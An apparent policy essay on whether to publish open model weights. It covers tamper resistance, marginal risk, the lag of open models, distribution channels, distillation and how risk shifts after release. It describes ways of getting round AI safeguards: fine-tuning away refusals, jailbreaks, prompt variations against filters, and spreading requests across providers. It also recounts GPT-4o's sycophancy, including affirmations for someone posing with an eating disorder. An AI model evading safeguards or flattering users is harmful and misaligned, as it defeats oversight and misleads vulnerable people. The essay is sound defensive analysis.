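Work in 2026 has strengthened the case for filtering training data over "unlearning", which means training a finished model to suppress knowledge it already has. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. An attacker needed 13 times as much retraining to restore the knowledge in a filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model as in one treated with a leading unlearning method, and the advantage grew with model size. *DETER* (2026) describes a way to suppress unwanted knowledge throughout the original training, which worked best in combination with filtering. The researchers tested it on models of up to about a billion parameters, using ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in, so it is unclear whether it would work on hazardous material in a model hundreds of times larger.

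Others try to make the refusals themselves harder to remove. PATCHER, from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), has some of the strongest results. The developer repeatedly simulates an attack, records how it shifts the weights, and trains the model to stay safe even with that shift added. After one type of attack, a model with ordinary safety training complied with 56% of harmful requests in a standard test, compared with 18% for a model with PATCHER. After another type, PATCHER only reduced compliance from 76% to 71%. The main experiments used a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) acknowledges that another method, BECON, slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it, and that stronger resistance somewhat reduces general performance.

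*Fool's Gold*, by Mark Russinovich of Microsoft (2026), describes a technique that makes a model answer fluently but get critical details wrong if someone removes its refusals. Across eight models, between 51% and 90% of answers to hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw. An attacker can get around this by asking the same question many times and looking for agreement among the answers. On one model, 64 attempts per question yielded a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the prompts, and the share was considerably higher for some other models. Russinovich tested mainly against attackers who had no independent way to check an answer. The defence would deter a novice more than a trained chemist, which may be preferable, since the novice needs the model more.

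Readers have good reason to discount results from a defence's own inventors, who often report that a model withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same kind of defence, the best methods applied after training hold for only several hundred training steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats that figure and treats careful selection of training data as the state of the art. *TamperBench* (2026), a common set of tests covering 21 open models and nine kinds of attack, is meant to make such claims comparable.

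A developer also can't prove that its model is safe by showing that the harmful information is gone. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical example in which a model holds none of that information, by two standard measures, yet recovers the capability in a single training step. How quickly a model can relearn something depends on how its weights are arranged as well as on what they contain. A developer therefore has to attack each new model to find out how well it resists tampering. The example doesn't refute the filtering experiments, which measured relearning directly.

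For now, a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should assume that attackers will remove the model's refusals, and should judge the model by what it can do without them.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A capable model without refusals isn't necessarily a reason to withhold it. Attackers may already have something just as good. What matters for the decision is the marginal risk:

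*marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it*

Expected harm is the probability of each harmful outcome multiplied by its severity, added up over all outcomes. The risk added by releasing a model is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it, which includes harm people could do anyway with existing open models, hosted models, search engines and textbooks. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues brought this comparison into the debate about open models in 2024 with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They criticised many studies of misuse for not comparing a model with what people could already do without it. In their framework, they start from a specific threat and the existing defences against it, then assess how much risk an open model adds and how easily society could defend against that added risk. Tse and colleagues note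 that most evaluations still don't make the comparison systematically.

The marginal risk of a release depends on the baseline used to measure it. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some serious crime, and each has a 0.1% chance of success with the tools now available, so we expect one success a year. If a new open model would raise that chance to 0.12%, its marginal risk is 0.2 successes a year. But if the chance was only 0.05% before any open models existed, the increase from that earlier baseline is 0.7 successes a year. Both calculations are correct, but the first describes the effect of this release and the second describes the effect of open models as a whole.

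The gpt-oss study has the same problem in a less obvious form. In biology, gpt-oss added a little compared with other open models and almost nothing compared with o3. But Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 with its refusals switched off, to stand in for attackers who get around a hosted model's safeguards. If filters and account bans stop most people who try this, attackers had access to less capability than the comparison assumed, and the release added more than it showed. This assumption has become more important as safeguards on hosted models have improved, because most attackers don't already have access to a dangerous ability behind filters like Fable 5's.

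Developers can also argue that a rival is about to publish a similar model, so their own release only brings the harm forward by a few months. This is sometimes true, but every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all act on it, they bring about the releases they predicted.

Several releases can each pass a test of marginal risk and together raise the risk to a level that nobody would have approved in a single step. In the invented example, one release raised the chance of success by a fifth. If three more releases each do the same to the level they find, the expected number of successes goes from 1 to 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 and 2.07 a year. The risk has roughly doubled, although each developer could honestly report a modest increase over what was already available. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal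 risk. A developer could do this by comparing each release with what was available on a fixed date as well as with the latest rival, and by setting a level of capability that it won't publish whatever others have done.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind closed models on 3 December 2026. He took the leading open model's score on an index combining many tests and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached three months earlier. By then the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every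 day until someone publishes a better open model. At earlier major releases it ranged from about two to six months.

Other estimates are somewhat longer. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Open models are further behind in cybersecurity, where release decisions have recently been hardest. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

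All of these estimates could be too short. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, and *How far behind are open models* suggests that such tests understate the gap by almost half, but adds that private tests may exaggerate it if outside companies run the open models badly. Closed developers also have unreleased models, as Raschka notes. But the comparison between released models is close to what matters for a release decision, because most attackers don't have access to a laboratory's private models.

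Open models lag leading models by three to seven months, so withholding a leading model's weights gives defenders only about that much time. Based on the cybersecurity estimates, those who received Mythos Preview in April 2026 could expect open models to reach a similar level by the autumn. The lag also gives governments a warning. They can test a hosted model now, and should expect people to be able to download a model with similar capabilities within about half a year.

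Delaying a release achieves much less for a developer further back. When Amazon released Ergo, the best American open model, on 1 December, it matched the level closed models had reached 175 days earlier, and the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available. Withholding Ergo would have done little to limit what attackers could download. A ban in one country has the same weakness, since models released elsewhere would remain available. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

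The developer of the strongest open model is in a different position, because nobody can download an equivalent elsewhere. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then opened wider access and an API, and published the weights last, after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, present this staged release as an example for other developers. The developer loses some goodwill during the weeks people wait for the download, but it sees how people use and misuse the model while it can still decide not to publish the weights.

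### Openness or restraint

Besides arguing that the risk is small, defenders of open weights point to the benefits for research. Outsiders can examine an open model directly, and some research into how models work internally is impossible without the weights. DeepSeek's release of R1 let safety researchers everywhere study a model close to the frontier. Those who favour restraint reply that a developer can give vetted researchers access without publishing the weights, and that much can be learned from smaller models, as the "Deep Ignorance" experiments show. They also point out that weights alone rarely let anyone reproduce a developer's work. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the full description of its training data that the usual definition of open source requires. However, vetting lets a company choose its own critics, and a company with something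 to hide is likely to exclude the researchers who would find it.

Publishing a model's weights can both help and harm security. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model keeps its patients' records in the building, can work without an internet connection and doesn't depend on a foreign supplier. The US government order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 would not have affected it. A security team can also investigate a break-in without sending the evidence to another company. But attackers get the same model. That is easier to accept for software, where defenders can use the model to repair their own systems, than for pathogens.

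Most users probably care mainly about price and competition. Mozilla reports that in September 2026 the best open model scored within three points of the leading closed model on a common index, at 60% of the price. Open models also serve people whom large companies have little commercial reason to serve. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa identify diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. These are good reasons to protect open models in general, but weaker reasons to publish the world's most capable model the day it is ready, since neither the broadcaster nor the farmers need it.

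The argument for restraint rests above all on irreversibility. A developer that waits too long loses some months of benefit but can still publish, while one that publishes too early cannot undo the release. The model may then turn out to have faults that nobody was looking for. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. But if researchers discovered after release that a model deceived its users in some dangerous way, the provider of a hosted model could withdraw it, whereas the developer of an open model could only publish a warning.

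Defenders of openness answer that closed models leak, as LLaMA did, and that users jailbreak them. They add that waiting does harm that may be just as hard to reverse. If three or four companies control every advanced model for a decade, the rest of the world may not be able to catch up afterwards, and those companies will have had great influence over the rules. This is a serious objection to keeping weights closed indefinitely, but a weak one to a delay of a few months.

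For most open-weight models, the case for openness is stronger. They are well behind the frontier, comparable models are already available, and withholding them would hurt honest users without hindering malicious ones. The case for openness fails for a model that would be the first downloadable one to give novices real help with a biological weapon. The marginal risk is large on any sensible baseline, a single user can cause the catastrophe, and the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. Tse and colleagues would suspend the release of a model that crosses a line of that kind. Decisions are harder for models just below the line, and the order of steps matters a great deal. Developers should first attack the model as a capable criminal would, then host it and watch what people do with it, and publish the weights last.

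## Distribution channels and the copies they create

A developer that hosts a model usually offers it through several channels. Anthropic's *Covered Models* page, for example, lists Claude Fable 5.2 as available in Anthropic's apps and API and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can open more channels. In many of them, another company is between the provider and the user, and the provider may never learn what that company knows.

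| Channel | Who knows the user | Who can hold prompts and outputs | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| Provider's API | The provider knows its customer; the customer knows the end users | The provider, unless the contract forbids it, and the customer | The provider |
| Cloud marketplace | The cloud company | Usually the cloud company | The cloud company |
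| Routing service | The router; the host behind it may not | Each host under its own terms; the router if the user agrees | The router or the host |
| Download site | The site, if it requires an account | Whoever runs the copy | The site, for new downloads only |
| Program that runs models locally | Often nobody else | The user | The program's model library, for new downloads only |
| Model built into a device | Usually the device maker | The device, unless a feature sends data to a server | The device maker, through an update |

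### What zero-retention contracts hide

A provider that sells access through an API knows its customer but often doesn't know the customer's users. Zed, which makes a code editor, passes programmers' requests on to model providers. Zed's *AI Privacy* page says its contracts forbid those providers from keeping the requests, except with models such as Anthropic's strongest ones.

Contracts of this kind promise "zero data retention". In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI commits not to keep a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, and its staff can't review them. Automated filters still check each request, but they can't compare it with earlier ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Without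 stored requests, a filter has to judge each variation separately.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 restored that view, but many banks and other regulated firms found it hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the customer keeps the logs in its own cloud account, Anthropic's software searches them for patterns of misuse, and any warning goes to the customer's staff. Until this is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing a rival system with early customers. That system also analyses related requests together without showing them to OpenAI's staff, but OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert.

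Alerting the customer does not help when the customer is the one misusing the model. A bank has good reason to act on a warning that someone has stolen an employee's password, but a front company set up to misuse the model would ignore any alert it received. Anthropic limits this risk by choosing which customers are eligible, keeping its real-time filters on, and reserving the right to withdraw the arrangement.

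### Clouds and routing services

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs the models on its Bedrock marketplace in accounts that their developers can't access. But when Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic wanted to see the model's traffic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to let Amazon send Anthropic their prompts and outputs for 30 days, with human review. According to AWS's *Data retention* page, Amazon now keeps the Fable traffic, may have its staff review it, and shares none of it with Anthropic. For OpenAI's hosted models, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page says that Amazon keeps only the traffic its classifiers flag. Amazon can suspend customers who break the rules or don't answer its questions.

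Microsoft likewise promises customers of its Foundry marketplace that OpenAI can't see what they send to OpenAI's models there. Approved customers can also have storage and human review switched off, though automated checks may continue. Claude is an exception on Foundry because Anthropic runs it on its own infrastructure.

An attacker who splits a job across OpenAI's API, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry leaves part of the evidence with each company. OpenAI would have to rely on Amazon and Microsoft to tell it about the rest.

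Routing services divide the evidence further. OpenRouter gives a user one account for many companies' models and forwards each request to a host. OpenRouter records technical details of every request, such as its length, but stores prompts under a user's account only with permission. According to OpenRouter's list of host policies, some hosts keep nothing, some keep prompts to prevent abuse, and others keep them longer and may train on them.

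Zero retention commonly has one exception, for child sexual abuse material. OpenRouter announced that from 27 October 2026 it would check all requests, including those under zero-retention terms, for such material and might keep what it flagged. OpenAI also retains images flagged as such material, because US law requires it to report them. Intermediaries could agree on similar exceptions for other dangers, but these would be harder to apply. An illegal image can be recognised without knowing who sent it or why, while a question about growing a virus may come from a vaccine laboratory.

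### How one open release becomes thousands of models

The operators of download sites such as Hugging Face, the largest, see who uploads a model and how often people request the files, but not what anyone does with them. Programs such as Ollama let users download a model and run it on their computers with a single command. Phone makers also build small models into their devices and can replace them through software updates, which gives the makers more control than the publisher of a downloadable model has, even if they never see a prompt.

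Once the weights are on a download site, other people start to change them. Some fine-tune the model for medicine or role-play, and others merge two models by combining their weights. Repackagers then compress the results through quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. If 500 people fine-tune a model and repackagers convert each version into three formats, one release becomes 500 altered models and 1,500 compressed copies. People can alter those in turn. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face and found many generations of derivatives.

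Groups that repackage developers' models have become important distributors. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records up to August 2025. Among models less than a year old, a community that prepares files for the program LM Studio accounted for 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account. Many people therefore use a model without ever having visited the page where its developer would post a warning or a corrected version.

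*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models. Their downloads reached 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million downloads and Meta's Llama family had 476 million. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives came from Qwen models, though this count excludes many compressed copies.

### Why downloads don't measure users

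Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files as a download. Many requests come from software that fetches the same small model each time it runs a test. Longpre and colleagues tried to correct for this by counting one download per user per day, but their counts for old models were still too high because outdated programs kept loading them. The two studies' totals aren't comparable because they count downloads differently.

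Download counts can also understate use. A bank that downloads a model once and installs it for 20,000 employees adds one to the count, and so does a cloud company that serves the model to the public. Copies downloaded from other sites, such as China's ModelScope, aren't counted.

Usage can fall while total downloads grow. Llama's downloads continued to accumulate during 2025, but Meta's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter, counting only each month's ten most used models, fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero a year later. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical users, either. Lambert and Brand find that the available measures mostly follow the same trends, so downloads are a fair guide to which model families are popular, though not to how many people use them.

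A model's popularity is also a poor indicator of its danger. About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, far fewer than the leading open models have. A regulator worried about biological weapons would learn more from knowing where a few of the most capable models run than from the total number of downloads.

### Models advertised as having no refusals

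In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed refusals. It found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Together they make up less than 1% of the models on the site. After someone released a tool that automated the removal of refusals in November 2025, the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

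At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, and most produced only one. Repackaging was much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies. 10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models. It classed a quarter of these projects as explicitly malicious, including tools for fraud and for writing malware. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%.

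A language model did the sorting, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement, so these figures are approximate. The search also missed private projects and other download sites. The most common size was 3 to 8 billion weights, and a model that small may answer any question about a pathogen but contain too little information to help. The study shows that people can very easily get a model that doesn't refuse requests, but it doesn't measure how much harm they do with it.

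### Resold accounts and stolen weights

Some distribution happens against the provider's wishes. Anthropic and other American companies don't sell access in certain countries, including China, and many students and researchers elsewhere can't afford their prices. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes the resulting shadow market, in which unofficial resellers offer leading models at a discount and without regional limits. The provider can see and ban a reseller's account but can't tell how many people use it. A reseller can also pass off a cheaper model as the one the buyer paid for.

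If someone steals a model's weights, copies can spread as LLaMA's did, and the provider may not know about the theft. Every host with its own copy is another place that must be secured. Bedrock, for example, has a separate account for each developer's models in every region where it operates. Wide distribution through clouds therefore makes theft a larger concern, even when the provider's own security is good.

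### Distillation and the September 2026 advisory

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, developers question a strong "teacher" model, select the best answers and train a "student" model on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. The student doesn't acquire all the teacher's capabilities, and training it still takes computing power. The filters around the teacher stay on the provider's servers, so the student's developer decides which safeguards to add.

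In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They allege that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from these models since late 2024, probably with their government's knowledge. The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but object to its use against the providers' terms and to the ways the companies hid it. According to the advisory, the companies spread their requests over APIs, clouds and routing services that obscure users' details, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", and used software that switched to another route when a provider blocked one.

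In the advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. However, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have combined separate episodes, but such a mistake makes the rest of the advisory harder to trust.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral and common technique, said some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry's Mao Ning had not read the reports but attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global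 Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Chinese officials had been somewhat more accommodating in private talks in Chengdu in July, where, a US official told Reuters, they defended distillation as standard practice but were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, without committing to anything specific.

The commerce ministry is right that training on another model's output is common, and Reuters notes that it isn't illegal. A company that trains on a model published for anyone to use has permission, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. A developer who buys access through a chain of resellers presumably knows that.

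It is less clear how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents Reuters found show that the practice is widespread, but measuring its effect would require training the same models without the American models' answers and comparing the results.

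How much distillation helps open-weight developers affects what a provider gains by withholding weights. The advisory alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an earlier model in the family that now leads the open-weight field. If distillation contributed much, Anthropic's decision to sell Fable 5 to the public helped shorten the few months before people could download a similar model. In that case, limiting access to vetted partners would have protected Anthropic's lead better than withholding the weights alone.

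### What intermediaries can do

Cloud providers can make access conditional on monitoring. Amazon's software rejects any request to Fable from a customer that hasn't agreed to retention and review, unless the customer has an exemption. This works as a technical control, but its value depends on how many customers are exempt. AWS says exempt customers in Anthropic's programme have zero retention until 31 December 2026, after which Amazon will keep their traffic too. Conditions based on a customer's country have worked less well, as the trade in resold accounts shows.

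The US agencies want providers, clouds and routing services to share what they know about suspicious accounts, because no single company can see a campaign spread across all of them. That is sensible, but companies can't compare logs that their contracts forbid them to keep. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This would spoil some stolen training data, but it would also give worse answers to honest customers suspected by mistake, who might rely on them without knowing they had been altered.

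Hugging Face can take down a model or close an account, but other people may already have copied the files to other accounts and sites. Action against three repackagers' accounts would affect half of the compressed no-refusal copies, but closing one of them would mostly remove ordinary models, because 10a Labs found that no-refusal models made up only 6% of its output. Another of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs says that this account's models are still available elsewhere, but it gathered its data before the removal and doesn't say how many remain. A second count would show whether the removal reduced supply or other volunteers replaced the missing copies.

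Labels help people trace a model's origin. Uploaders on Hugging Face can name the model they started from, and Lambert and Brand used those labels to count derivatives. But an uploader who wants to hide a model's origin can omit the label. A label such as "uncensored" also advertises the model, and one large repackager apparently used such words to choose which models to copy.

Making a model less convenient to install may do more to limit its use than deleting it. The number of GitHub projects using no-refusal models began to climb in mid-2025, months before the surge in new models and about when Ollama's library matured. One family of these models, available in that library by default, accounted for 30% of the projects. This is only a correlation, and many things changed in AI during 2025. If the library did cause the growth, Ollama could discourage many casual users by removing those models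 from it, though a capable attacker would download the files from somewhere else.

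## How a model's risk changes after release

Before release, a provider tests a model with certain prompts and tools, a limited amount of computing power and the safeguards in place at the time. It then judges the risk based on the users it expects and society's current defences. Any of these can change within weeks, so the assessment can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a frontier system's capabilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the systems around it, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their models.

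| Cause of change | Do the weights stay the same? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | Yes, if users only improve their prompts | Someone finds a wording that gets more accurate answers |
| New tools and agent software | Usually | A chatbot gains a web browser and can run code |
| More computation per answer | Yes | A user lets the model work for hours instead of minutes |
| Provider updates | No after retraining; yes if only instructions or filters change | OpenAI retrains GPT-4o |
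| Fine-tuning by others | No in the altered copy; yes in the original | Someone trains an open-weight model on hacking exercises |
| New ways around safeguards | Yes | Someone publishes a prompt that gets past a model's refusals |
| Wider use | Yes | People start asking a chatbot for medical advice |
| Changes in the world's defences | Yes | Software makers patch flaws that a model can exploit |

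### Better prompts, tools and agent software

Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared many elicitation techniques by estimating how much extra training would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with C operations performs as well with a technique as a model trained with C′ operations does without it, the technique's "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Asking a model to think step by step had a gain above 9 on many tests and required no extra training. Techniques that involved fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

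These estimates come from other researchers' results on very old models, and a gain on one kind of task may not carry over to others. But they show a weakness in rules based on training compute. A model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations is well below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but a technique that helps as much as a fivefold increase in training compute on a given task would make it perform that task like a model above the threshold without the technique. Bengio and colleagues raise a similar concern about computation spent on each answer.

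More recent measurements concern agents, models that carry out a task in many steps. The software around an agent, often called a harness or scaffold, runs its commands, returns the results and controls how much of the earlier work stays in the model's input. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined public results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software faults. With the same model, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 19.4 percentage points, almost as much as the Claude models' scores differed from each other in a single harness. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found a difference of up to 28 points for one model on GAIA, a test for general AI assistants.

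A careful provider already tests with a good harness, so the performance gap between the best and worst harnesses overstates how much a model is likely to improve after release. That improvement depends on how far later harnesses outperform the best one available at release, which these studies didn't measure.

On routine software repair in Hu and colleagues' study, one advanced harness added 13.6 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only about 5.5 to a stronger model. On larger, open-ended programming jobs, however, only the more capable models could make good use of complex harnesses. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their harnesses, but on harder questions the most capable Anthropic model gained the most. Providers therefore can't count on harnesses having less effect on risk as models improve.

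Newer models can also write better software for older ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers had several models build harnesses for the small model GPT-5.4-mini and tested it on questions about what people believe and intend. Every harness raised its scores substantially, some by more than switching to the full GPT-5.4 without a harness did. These questions have little to do with weapons or hacking, but people could use the same approach on any task that a program can score.

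### More computation per answer

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (word-pieces) a model may process in a test, because long tests are expensive. A model may therefore fail only because it ran out of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models with unusually large token budgets. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by 11.7 percentage points on average, though this was on only 12 problems and results differed widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. Scores on HealthBench, a medical test, hardly changed.

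Some of these gains depended on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points with feedback on whether each attempt was correct and 8.3 points without it. Hackers often get such feedback automatically, because an attack either opens the system or fails.

Models can complete much longer cybersecurity tasks when they can use more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need for them. At 80% reliability, the leading models could complete tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. One simulated attack on a network would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

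Budgets of this size are affordable. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate might rise from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million, which could move it across a risk-assessment threshold.

A provider can find many of these gains before release by testing with large budgets, but it can't know what users will be able to afford as computation gets cheaper. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore recommends that providers publish a measured capability as a lower bound, along with the test conditions. Davidson and colleagues suggest leaving a "safety buffer" by introducing protective measures at a capability level somewhat below the dangerous one. Based on AISI's figures, the buffer for hacking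 would have to be wide.

### Fine-tuning and new ways around safeguards

Fine-tuning an open-weight model can remove its refusals and also make it more skilled. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tried five ways of making one of Alibaba's coding models better at hacking. They allowed more attempts and longer sessions, had the model revise its own prompts and workflow, and trained it on its own successful solutions, which was the only method that changed its weights. With the equivalent of eight hours on one high-end chip, and no help from a stronger model, an attacker could raise the model's score on a set of high-school hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to its starting score.

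The exercises were easy and the model is old, but the budget was tiny. The gains would probably be smaller against many live systems, because a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords, while an attacker can try hundreds of times to break into a program copied onto their own computer.

Safeguards can also fail without any change to the model, as they did when Amazon's researchers got past those of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. A published jailbreak can spread quickly because copying it takes very little skill, even if finding it took skill. Until the provider adds a new filter, as Anthropic did, its earlier test results overstate how well the safeguards work.

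### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

A provider can change a model substantially and keep its name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year of its launch, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In each update, it trained the model to give answers that scored well on several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users liked them. For the April 2025 version, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

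OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy, and the company's launch process had no test for it. OpenAI relied on the good results and released the new version. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal, which was whether people liked an answer when they read it, and flattering answers do well on both.

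The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message. This reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

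The faulty version was therefore in use for up to five days, in a product that had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In that first account, which Willison (2025) called "relatively thin", OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. An outside researcher who had tested GPT-4o in March would have had no notice that the results might no longer apply. OpenAI promised to announce even small updates, add tests for sycophancy, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when its measurements looked good.

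### Wider use and the limits of testing

OpenAI noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A model that tends to agree with users does more harm when someone asks whether to stop taking medication than when they want help with an email. A model can become riskier just because people start using it for different things.

Growth in the number of uses matters too, because a failure too rare to appear in testing can still happen many times in practice. Suppose a provider runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

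*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and the approximation is good when n is large. After ten thousand clean tests, the failure rate could still be 0.03%, or 300,000 failures in a billion similar uses. The true number may be far lower, but the tests can't show that. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses, the provider would need three billion clean tests.

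*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use the same rule when a suspected side effect doesn't appear in their trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Thoroughness matters just as much for AI. If the software that grades a model's answers misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 0.06%. The tests must also be independent. Ten thousand prompts made by rewording a hundred questions may give the provider little more information than a hundred tests would, and after a hundred tests with no failures, the failure rate could still be 3%.

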